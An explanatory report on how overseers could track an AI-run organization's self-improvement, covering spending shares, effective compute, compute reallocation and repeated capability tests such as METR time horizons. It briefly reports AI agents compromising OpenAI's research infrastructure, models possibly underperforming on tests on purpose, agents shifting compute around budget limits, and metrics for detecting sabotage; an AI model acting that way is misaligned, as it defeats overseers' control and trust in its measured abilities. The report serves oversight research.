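# Measuring how fast an organization's own AI improves, as a check on what it reports spending

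## Why measure growth as well as spending

An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or laboratory in which AI systems do most of the work and make many of the decisions. Nobody has yet studied one that fully fits this description, although several AI developers have moved some way towards it. Like any other organization, it would have a purpose outside itself, such as treating patients or paying benefits, and it would also have to maintain its own equipment, the most important of which would be the AI. Self-improvement is the work of making that AI more capable, and the AI may come to do a growing share of this work.

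Much of what an organization does to improve its own AI is ordinary upkeep. A benefits agency whose AI misreads one claim in twenty has good reason to pay for a better system, and claimants gain from it. The concern is that AI systems with influence over a budget could steer resources towards their own development well past the point where anyone outside the organization benefits. The obvious figure for overseers to watch is the spending share, the fraction of an organization's money or computing power that its accountants assign to improving its own AI. If that fraction climbs from 5% to 20% in a few years while services to the public stay the same, the organization appears to be working for its own benefit.

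In its most extreme form, the concern is that AI development will become a loop in which each generation of AI helps to design the next. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that leading laboratories will soon have automated workforces in the hundreds of thousands, whose only objective will be to make themselves smarter. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites interview-based research in which the pace of AI progress could rise by a factor of two to twenty once AI does the research. The claim that such a loop exists is about how fast capability grows, and nobody can confirm or refute it from a budget alone.

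### Models, compute and agents

A model is the core of an AI system. It consists of a very large set of numbers and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers set the numbers through training, in which the program processes huge quantities of text and practice tasks, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers after each batch to bring the output closer to what the developers want. Training a large model can take months, and engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, which they can test, use or train further. An internal model is a model or checkpoint that the organization itself uses, whether or not customers ever get access to it.

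Compute is the processing capacity this work uses. Engineers measure it in chip-hours or arithmetic operations, and accountants measure it in dollars. Training uses compute to make a model, and inference uses compute to run one, such as when it answers a customer or carries out a step of an automated task. The same chips can often do both jobs, so the split between training and inference in a company's books depends on how its staff classify the work.

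A model on its own only responds to what it receives. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 448*, a newsletter on AI research, describes how developers turn a model into an agent by giving it tools and specialized instructions and letting it operate over time. His example is CUDA Agent, which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University made to write code for graphics processors. They first trained an existing model further on 6,000 examples, then connected it to tools for running commands, finding and editing files, and keeping a to-do list. The agent measures how fast a piece of code runs, rewrites it, compiles and tests the new version, and repeats this until the result beats a standard optimizer by 5%. The software around the model (tools, memory, instructions, retries) is called the scaffold. Engineers can make a system more capable by improving the scaffold without changing the model.

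CUDA Agent also shows why spending on self-improvement is hard to classify. Faster code for graphics processors makes later models cheaper to train, so the project contributes to self-improvement, but a company could reasonably record its cost under model training, engineering tools or computing infrastructure.

### What an accounting share leaves out

To calculate a spending share, an accountant divides the payments that carry one label by all payments. A closely related ratio appears in the most complete proposal for measuring how far AI does AI research, by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They call it the capital share of AI research and development (R&D):

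capital share = (compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending on labour, compute and everything else) × 100

The spending share is meant to show how much of the whole organization's effort goes into its own AI, and the capital share is meant to show how far machines have replaced people within the research budget. Chan and colleagues expect the capital share to rise as AI takes over work from staff, but warn that it could also rise because of larger training runs, changes in the price of compute, or waste.

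A change in the price of compute changes the capital share even if the same people run the same experiments and get the same results. Suppose a laboratory spends $60 million on compute for research and $40 million on salaries and other costs, which gives a capital share of 60%. If compute becomes a quarter more expensive, the same experiments cost $75 million out of a total of $115 million, and the share rises to 65%. If the price halves instead, they cost $30 million out of $70 million, and the share falls to 43%.

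Spending ratios also don't measure results. Two organizations can each spend 15% of their budgets on improving their AI, and one may end the year with a far better system while the other has a failed training run. Capability can also grow while the share of spending stays the same, through better methods or through work that accountants record under another heading. There is some evidence of this from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's internal data in 2026. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that METR estimated test scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Anyone who tracked only that compute would have missed the change. The company's spending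 on running agents may well have risen in the same months, but that would count as inference.

An organization's total compute can stay steady while its use changes. In August 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, placed security restrictions on work with its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its September report on AI in its own research, the processors assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2% in the following week. Other models used about 85% of the freed capacity, and the total barely changed.

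### Inputs, outputs and use

Self-improvement can be measured at different points in the process. Input measures count the money, compute, staff time and data that go in. Output measures concern what comes out, above all how capable the resulting AI is. A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), makes much the same division, with the research process in the middle.

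Internal use of AI is harder to classify as an input or an output. OpenAI counts its coding agents among the inputs, which makes sense for a company explaining how it built its next model. But for an overseer who wants to know what earlier spending achieved, the agents' current work is a result of that spending, so it belongs with the output-side indicators, which measure what the spending produced or enabled. Usage in dollars, such as the $2,400 a day that OpenAI reports for its median researcher in October 2026, is in effect another spending figure, so a count of the tasks that agents finish correctly is closer to a measure of output.

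An organization can track three indicators of what its AI development produces. It can give its models the same tasks at regular intervals to measure how capable they are and how fast they are improving. It can count new versions, including internal ones, to see how often it replaces the systems it works with. Records of internal use can help it estimate how much of its own work those systems now do.

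These questions can have different answers at the same moment. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts drawn from test results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI inside their companies. He argues that real research work is messier than the tests and that agents manage much shorter tasks there. He finds that the length of task agents could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. His comparison is a good reason not to treat test scores as a record of work done. That doesn't make the tests worthless, because the in-house data have a weakness too. OpenAI cautioned that its success rates partly reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Measured gains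 will be slower than on a fixed test if staff hand over harder work as agents improve, and faster if they learn to delegate only what agents do well.

The easiest measures to collect are not necessarily the most useful. OpenAI's September report describes the amount of code teams produce as relatively easy to collect but hard to interpret, because its relation to research progress is uncertain. Success rates on real research tasks could be more useful, but the company says they are complex to develop and validate.

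### The framework of fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues, who work mainly at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published their proposal in March 2026. They define AI R&D automation as the use of AI for any part of the research process, from choosing ideas to designing and running experiments to analysing the results. They want to track how far this automation has gone, how fast AI is progressing, and whether human oversight keeps up. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They sort their fourteen metrics into four groups by how a company would collect the data.

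| Group | Where the data come from | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Controlled tests of AI systems | Performance on AI research tasks; the same performance compared with people and with human-AI teams; how often oversight catches an AI under instructions to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score |
| Survey | Answers from staff | Views on AI use and productivity gains; AI involvement in high-stakes decisions |
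| Operational | Records of research as it happens | How researchers divide their time; defects in AI-generated work; incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert real research |
| Organizational | Accounts, personnel records and policies | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance; division of compute among activities; capital share of R&D spending; what AI systems may do with or without human approval |

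This scheme uses both spending and capability measures because, as Chan and colleagues write, "no single metric perfectly correlates" with automation or its effects. Each is needed to offset weaknesses in the others. The capital share alone does not show whether an organization is paying for a larger training run or for more agents. The division of compute does, because it lists the stages of training, experiments, internal inference and customer inference separately. If internal inference grows faster than customer inference, automation is a more likely explanation than business growth.

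The capability measures have gaps too. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, can be measured by how much compute it takes to reach a given score. If that amount halves in a year, efficiency has doubled. But the compute needed to score 50% on a test could fall every year while the best score anyone can reach stays at 75%, and the measure would show only progress. Ordinary test scores can also mislead, for instance when test questions leak into the training data. In a newsletter post also titled *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues add that tests of AI research ability saturate quickly, meaning that they become too easy to tell new models apart. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR designed the tests behind it to avoid saturation, but Chan and colleagues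 say that they saturate quickly too.

The proposal sets out what to measure but reports no measurements. None of its fourteen metrics counts new versions, so that indicator has to come from elsewhere. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their metrics show automation only after it has happened. A more troubling problem they raise is that AI could take over nearly every research task while progress still waited on one human contribution, such as setting the overall direction. The metrics would then show extensive automation but little acceleration. If AI later took over that task too, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics hardly changed.

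### Evidence from AI developers

The available data come from AI developers where people are in charge. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), finds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. According to OpenAI's September report, people set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. METR reports that human researchers remain in control at Anthropic and that most of the acceleration comes from their use of AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will matter more soon.

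Developers' figures cannot establish a normal level for other organizations. A developer's product is better AI, so its investors pay for a high spending share, but the same share in an AI-run hospital would be startling. The figures are more useful for testing the indicators, because developers' systems have improved quickly and their staff have started to record how. Most AI-run organizations would probably rent their models from a developer, so new versions would come from outside and their cost would appear as a fee. These organizations could still test the systems they use and log the work those systems do.

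The developers also control most of what outsiders know. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by leading laboratories on how much of their research AI does, or on how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI's ideas. METR had unusual access at Anthropic, yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. But he argued, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Outsiders can still compare Anthropic's scores for its released models with independent tests,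 but to learn why those scores rose faster, they have to rely on METR's judgement of documents they cannot see.

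## How AI can improve while the spending share stays flat

An organization buys compute, and its staff or its agents use algorithms and data to turn that compute into a better system. The spending share covers only the purchase, so it can stay flat while the AI improves because compute gets cheaper or the same amount of compute produces a better model. It also leaves out any work on the AI that accountants record under another heading, which can happen through ordinary bookkeeping.

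### From money to effective compute

Researchers often combine these effects in a quantity called effective compute, which is the amount of compute that goes into training a model, adjusted for how good the training methods are. Suppose engineers find a method that reaches the same test score with half the compute. A model that they train with 100 units of compute and the new method then has 200 units of effective compute, because the old method would have needed 200 units to match it. As a formula:

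effective training compute = (spending ÷ price of compute) × algorithmic efficiency

The growth of effective compute therefore has three parts:

growth in effective training compute = growth in spending − growth in compute price + growth in algorithmic efficiency

This sum is exact if each growth figure is the logarithm of the ratio of the new value to the old one. Adding ordinary percentages gives the wrong answer when the changes are large, so it is easier to multiply the ratios.

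A hypothetical organization has a budget of 100 units of money in each of two years, and its accountants book 30 of them as model development each year. Between the two years, the price of compute falls by 30% and algorithmic efficiency triples.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 100 | 100 |
| Booked as model development | 30 | 30 |
| Spending share | 30% | 30% |
| Price of a unit of compute | 1.00 | 0.70 |
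| Compute bought | 30 | 42.9 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 3 |
| Effective training compute | 30 | 128.6 |

Effective compute rises about 4.3 times while the spending share stays at 30%. Cheaper compute adds 0.36 to its natural logarithm and better methods add 1.10, so better methods account for about three quarters of the growth and higher spending for none of it. The organization could have cut its model development budget from 30 units to 7 and still matched the previous year's effective compute. Anyone who read only the accounts would then have thought it was winding down work on its own AI.

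Suppose that in the second year the organization also spends 15 units on running AI agents that write training code, launch experiments and repair failed jobs. Its accountants book these costs as engineering tools and operations. The spending share is still 30%, but 45 of the 100 units now go into self-improvement. The formula's training spending should not include the 15 units, because running an agent does not train the next model. If the agents work well, they raise algorithmic efficiency, perhaps in the following year, and that gain doesn't appear in the spending share either.

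Effective compute is not the same as capability. Test results usually improve modestly each time effective compute multiplies, so 4.3 times as much does not make a model 4.3 times as good. The formula also leaves out gains made after training, such as those from a better scaffold.

### Better algorithms and data

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute models from different years needed to reach the same score. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to the scale of its training, with a term for the improvement in methods over time. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to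 14 months.

Converted to a yearly rate, the central estimate is that efficiency grew by a factor of 2.8 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3. The tripling in the invented example is therefore close to the historical average. If the ends of the interval replace the tripling, effective compute grows by a factor of anywhere from 2.6 to 7.5 while the spending share stays at 30%. That is a wide range for an overseer, and the efficiency estimates come from a period that ended in 2023.

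The measured rate of improvement also depends on which score the researchers hold fixed. In image recognition, the usual score is accuracy, the share of images that a model labels correctly at its first attempt. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months. For 80% accuracy it halved every 6.7 months, and for 88%, close to the best result of the time, every 0.67 months. The last figure implies that efficiency grew about 250,000 times in a year, which is not credible as a trend. A likely explanation is that the first model to reach a record score is often large and wasteful, so later models can match it with far less compute. An organization could therefore make its progress look fast or slow by choosing which score to hold fixed.

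Efficiency gains also grow with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which processes text one step at a time. At the performance a transformer reaches with 10^15 arithmetic operations, a very small training run, all the innovations they tested together improved efficiency about 7.9 times. In a footnote to their efficiency metric, Chan and colleagues cite this comparison for the gain from switching from the LSTM to the transformer alone, which was 6.3 times at 10^15 operations and 26 times at thirty times that scale.

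The growth formula treats spending and efficiency as separate, but they are linked if a method works better in larger training runs. An organization that buys more compute then also gets more from its existing algorithms, so some of the growth that the formula attributes to better methods comes from a larger budget. For the same reason, an AI-run hospital that trains small models on its own records cannot assume that it gets the same efficiency gains as a leading laboratory.

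Gundlach and colleagues also found that progress came in jumps, separated by long periods of small refinements. At 2023 levels of compute, the move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain, measured in logarithms. Most of the rest came from a better rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. An organization might therefore measure little change in its efficiency for several years and then a large change in one year. If its efficiency tripled that year, that would not by itself be a sign that its AI had taken over the research.

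Chan and colleagues would like companies to report efficiency gains for both training and running a model, and rate this as moderately to highly feasible. The main obstacle is that an accurate estimate may require a company to train extra models that it will never use. They suggest that companies could save money by measuring only the later stages of training, or by making rough estimates from runs they have already completed. They warn that the metric doesn't separate better algorithms from better data or larger training runs. The metric also can't show whether AI or people found the better algorithms.

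One possible fixed score is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on, so a lower figure is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers use it to compare their models, and he published OpenAI's own figures for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. However, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to further training after pretraining and to models that reason at length before they answer. An overseer who used pretraining perplexity as the fixed score would have found almost no improvement in those years.

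Perplexity also depends on how developers divide text into pieces, which makes model families hard to compare, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text. Still, a METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus supported the proposal in a personal capacity, calling perplexity a much better guide than compute alone because gains in compute efficiency appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. That fits what METR found at Anthropic, where faster growth in training compute did not explain the faster rise in test scores.

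Data can improve a model just as algorithms can, and its cost is even easier to record under another heading. If clerks at a benefits agency correct the AI's mistakes while processing claims, their corrections are also excellent training examples. The agency would reasonably book the clerks' salaries as claims processing, and if AI agents do the correcting, their running costs go into the same account. This work will make the next model better without adding to what the agency reports spending on model development.

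### Cheaper compute

The simplest way for a flat budget to buy more training is for the price of compute to fall. Chips improve, suppliers compete, and engineers find ways to run the same program on fewer processors. OpenAI's *AI and compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew roughly tenfold a year from 2012 to 2017. It attributed part of the increase to hardware that does more operations for the same price, but most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Epoch AI's later *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2018 for the leading models, and about fivefold a year for the largest language models.

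Spending has driven most of the growth in developers' compute, and a rising budget is easy to notice. An organization with a fixed budget depends much more on falling prices to get more compute. In the invented example, lower prices alone let the organization buy 43% more compute with the same 30 units of money.

A developer can also choose how to price its internal use of its own models, either at what customers pay or at what the computing costs. OpenAI reports its researchers' use of agents at customer prices, which is a sensible way to show the scale of the activity but isn't what the company pays. Switching from one method to the other could raise or lower a developer's spending share without any change in the work.

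One remedy is to count compute in physical units. Chan and colleagues' metric for the distribution of compute does this by counting the arithmetic operations in each stage of research. Such a count would show the 43% increase in the example, but not the tripling in efficiency. Also, if a breakthrough lets engineers do the same training with less compute, the training category shrinks even though the organization's AI is improving faster. Chan and colleagues advise caution for this reason, and because market changes can move compute between internal use and customers.

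### Running costs of internal agents

Agents have made the booking problem larger because they now cost a lot to run. In mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At the median rate, 1,000 researchers would use $150 million of inference in a year of 250 working days, and the average must be well above the median because some people use more than ten times as much. An organization that books all this inference as software tools leaves a large part of its research effort out of the spending share.

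The work is often hard to label. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by research activity and found that research and infrastructure code dominated in January 2026. By August that category had grown, but technical help and monitoring of training runs had also increased notably. Staff said agents are particularly good at fixing problems with internal research systems. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed reported falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. Most organizations would class this kind of technical support as operations, but at OpenAI it removes one of the delays in research on the next model.

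Chan and colleagues suggest that companies use a classifier, a program that assigns items to categories, to tag each job sent to a computing cluster. Another could tag the logs of internal agents and chats. This should work better than asking accountants to divide a monthly bill, because the tags would be based on what the agent did. Some work would still be hard to classify. For example, an agent that speeds up a database may help the payroll department in the morning and a training run in the afternoon. In an AI-run organization, where the same agents do almost everything, much of the computing bill could be for such shared work, and the rules for dividing it would largely determine the spending share.

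### Scaffolds built by product teams

An organization can also improve its AI without training a model. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's Astra model on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two scaffolds. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the same model scored 63% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 99.9% with a particularly powerful one.

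Product teams routinely build scaffolds, paid for from product development budgets, because customers want agents that remember earlier work and use tools reliably. If the organization's own agents run on the same software, they improve too, without any spending on model development. Even a company that tracked its training compute closely would not see this improvement there. The method is well known. Chan and colleagues draw on a 2023 paper about it by Davidson and others, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*.

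A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other work. Engineers can tune a scaffold to the format of a particular test, and Fortune asks whether developers are improving their systems or only their scores. The jump from 63% to 99.9% is evidence that the software around a model can matter a great deal, but it is not a good estimate of how much that software matters for research or for processing benefit claims. Repeated tests can detect such gains only if they use the scaffold that the organization actually works with.

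### Work under a label nobody watches

The clearest published case of research moving between categories comes from OpenAI in July and August 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service it used to run training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. Reinforcement learning compute dropped sharply while teams adapted, and the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Some work on Astra-class models continued, but between 20 July and 6 August most of that work, measured by processor allocation, was runs to test the new safety and security measures.

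On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks, and OpenAI required its staff to run the model in more secure research environments. The number of processors allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, on top of the earlier reduction. Other classes of model took up about 85% of the freed capacity, which raised their allocation by 17.2%.

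These percentages imply that the other model classes had almost three times as much compute as the Astra class before the restrictions, since a 17.2% rise in their compute replaced 85% of the Astra class's 59.2% fall. The Astra class therefore went from about a quarter of total reinforcement learning compute to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. An overseer who followed only the total would have concluded that almost nothing had happened, while one who followed only Astra compute would have concluded that work on the company's most capable model had collapsed.

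Each conclusion would be partly right. The restrictions did move compute away from the model that worried the company, as intended, but the compute stayed in the company's research programme. OpenAI interprets the pattern as substitution and says it matches reports from researchers who found other uses for the processors. It also concludes that compute is "valuable and flexible", so any new control will tend to push it into other research. The data cover a single week and only some of OpenAI's computing, and they don't show how much capability the other models gained from the extra compute.

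OpenAI described this shift in public, but the same shift could happen unannounced in an AI-run organization with a limit on its model development budget. Agents that could no longer train the main model might use the capacity to train a smaller one, generate training data, or improve the tools that run both models. This could happen without any intent to evade the limit, as long as the agents had many useful projects and some idle processors.

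An overseer who tracks purchases of chips would also miss training runs on rented compute, which may appear as a cloud service fee. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers rely mainly on capacity rented from other companies. Outside estimates do not solve this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives figures for five leading developers, but these combine research, training and inference, so they show a developer's total compute use but not how much of it goes into better AI.

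### The compute shares Anthropic published

Few developers have published how they divide their research compute, but Anthropic did so in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of three measurements that the company wants the public to be able to follow. In a statement in Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), Anthropic says that understanding better how it produces models makes it easier to relate inputs such as compute to outputs such as capabilities.

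Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 6% of the compute for AI R&D went to safety work in the week from 13 to 20 July 2026. For research driven by AI agents, the share was about 12%. Safety work here includes alignment (which aims to make AI systems act as people intend), interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and safety tests.

If the R&D total includes the agents' compute, the 12% of agents' compute used for safety cannot exceed the 6% of total R&D compute used for safety. Agent-driven research therefore used at most about half of Anthropic's R&D compute that week, and possibly much less.

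Anthropic cautions against reading the safety share as a measure of how much it cares about safety. Safety research can take a lot of staff time without needing as much compute as training a leading model. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company considers the shares conservative estimates. The company also expects its measurements to change if developers agree to slow down together.

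The same caveat applies to the other 94%. That category will include research with no effect on the next model, and safety work can also make models more capable, so the figure doesn't measure the share of research compute that goes into self-improvement. A better method for detecting errors in a model's reasoning, for instance, can also help train the model to make fewer errors. A share of R&D compute also can't show whether R&D as a whole is growing relative to the service that customers receive. For that, an overseer would need the company's total compute for each month, broken down into categories that stay the same.

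### When spending rises and capability does not

A spending share can also give a false alarm when prices rise. According to a May 2026 analysis summarized on Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If compute becomes 20% more expensive, the organization in the earlier example has to spend 36 units instead of 30 to train the same model.

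Safety measures can also raise the spending share without improving the model. Forkast, a news outlet, reports a 20% monitoring overhead for OpenAI's Astra model and describes it as a new, permanent cost. If monitoring adds a fifth to the organization's bill on top of the price increase, the organization spends about 43 units. On an unchanged total budget, its spending share has risen from 30% to about 43%, and the model is no better. An overseer who treated the increase as evidence of self-dealing would punish the organization for a chip shortage and for monitoring its own agents more carefully.

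Some training runs fail, and the accounts record them at the same cost as successful ones. A large run can also produce a real gain at a pace that cannot be sustained. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers this as one explanation for the jump in test scores with Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests that it was about five times as large. If so, Anthropic may have brought future progress forward by spending more on one round of training, and it could not keep increasing its compute at that rate.

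The capital share has the same weakness, and even a full breakdown of compute by activity cannot show whether a training run succeeded. The quickest way to find out is to test the resulting model.

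## Testing the organization's own models at regular intervals

A capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do, using a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. A single evaluation shows how capable the system is on one day. To measure how fast it is improving, testers have to give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to each model the organization uses. For example, a benefits agency could keep 500 past claims whose correct decisions it knows and test its AI on them every three months. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90% in a year, the agency knows that its AI has improved, regardless of the spending it reports.

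Chan and colleagues count tests of AI research ability among the easiest of their metrics for companies to start tracking. The tests are fairly simple to run, but the results are hard to keep comparable over several years because the models, the software around them and the tests themselves all change.

### Building a series

Testers first have to decide whether to test the bare model or the model with its scaffold, the software around it. If they use the same basic scaffold every time, any rise in the score beyond chance comes from the model. If they use the organization's working scaffold, the score also rises when engineers improve the tools or the instructions. An overseer looking for hidden self-improvement needs at least the scores with the working scaffold. Running both tests shows how much of a gain came from the scaffold.

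The choice of models matters as much. METR's public record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, covers only publicly available models, and METR warns that it lacks the staff to test all of them. That is reasonable for a nonprofit, but an organization's overseers need results for every model in internal use. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's test scores from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. He adds that anyone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

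The tasks should range from ones the current model nearly always solves to ones it nearly always fails, so that they can also measure later models. Testers also need to keep the tasks out of the training data, because a model trained on a question may answer it from memory. METR keeps its tasks private, and when it tests an openly available model it looks for a computing provider that stores none of the data. It also adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, so that engineers don't tune the system to the tasks used for the measurement.

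With more tasks, the series can detect smaller changes. Suppose the agency's AI gets 80% of 100 claims right in one quarter and 84% of 100 different claims in the next. The difference has a standard error of about 5.4 percentage points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. With 2,500 claims each time, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points, and the same gain would be fairly convincing. Repeating each task helps too, because an agent may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. METR currently runs each task six times.

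Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance. At METR this includes choosing a suitable scaffold and fixing failures that have nothing to do with the model's ability. If engineers spend two days on this for one model and two weeks for its successor, some of the measured gain comes from their extra work. It is better to give every model the same number of staff hours and the same limit on running costs, and to check whether it ran out of budget before it finished. Settings should be allowed to differ between models, because a newer model may need different tools or more room to reason. These rules cannot rule out that a model is scoring low on purpose.

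The organization also needs a schedule for its tests. Tests on fixed calendar dates produce regular data and can detect a better scaffold even when the model stays the same. Tests of each checkpoint show when during training a gain appeared, but they are expensive. Tests before internal use ensure that no unmeasured model starts work on the organization's systems, including the next model. The organization could run a short test on every important checkpoint and a full test before internal use, with at least one full test every quarter. A full test can take weeks. METR says that its roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but that repairs and checks usually stretch the process to at least one or two weeks.

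Whenever the tasks change, testers have to run some older models on the new set to separate the effect of the change from the progress of newer models. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a suite called Time Horizon 1.1, which had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original. It also changed the software that runs the tests and corrected or removed tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. METR then re-estimated the results of 14 models on the new suite, and each estimate changed somewhat.

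Old models can become unavailable, however. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested models going back to 2019, but OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3, so they used the closest substitute. An organization that trains its own models can avoid this by keeping copies. One that rents them should run any new tests on an old version before the supplier withdraws it.

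### Time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time, whereas a percentage score is only meaningful for one set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to speed up a piece of trading software. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of a few very slow attempts. Then they had AI agents attempt each task about eight times.

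Agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues describe this with a logistic curve:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%. The researchers know t and the agent's successes and failures, and they use a standard fitting procedure to find the values of h and β that best match them.

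Suppose one model has a horizon of four hours and its successor has one of eight hours, and β is 0.8 for both, using natural logarithms.

| Time the task takes a person | Success rate, 4-hour horizon | Success rate, 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 75% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 64% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 36% |

The horizon has doubled, but the success rate on any of these tasks has risen by less than 15 percentage points. An organization that needs reliable work should measure the horizon at a higher success rate. In this example, the older model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is only about 42 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A benefits agency might want a 99% horizon, but METR says that measuring this would take many more tasks, all of them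 very short.

In the 2025 data, the 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Across all leading models since 2019, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives later estimates of three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a recent doubling time of roughly four months.

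These figures do not mean that an AI can do any job that takes a person a few hours. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and definite scoring, and the people it timed were new to the work. On a small sample of METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A one-hour horizon measured against the maintainers could therefore be most of a working day measured against contractors. If an organization keeps using the same comparison group, the choice of group affects the level of its results much more than their growth.

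The growth rate is also less sensitive to how hard the chosen tasks are. If they are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the trend changes little. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by accounting for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would distort the doubling time too, but this bias remains untested.

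A more basic problem is that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 newer tasks, letting the data determine the shape of the curve. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's formula did.

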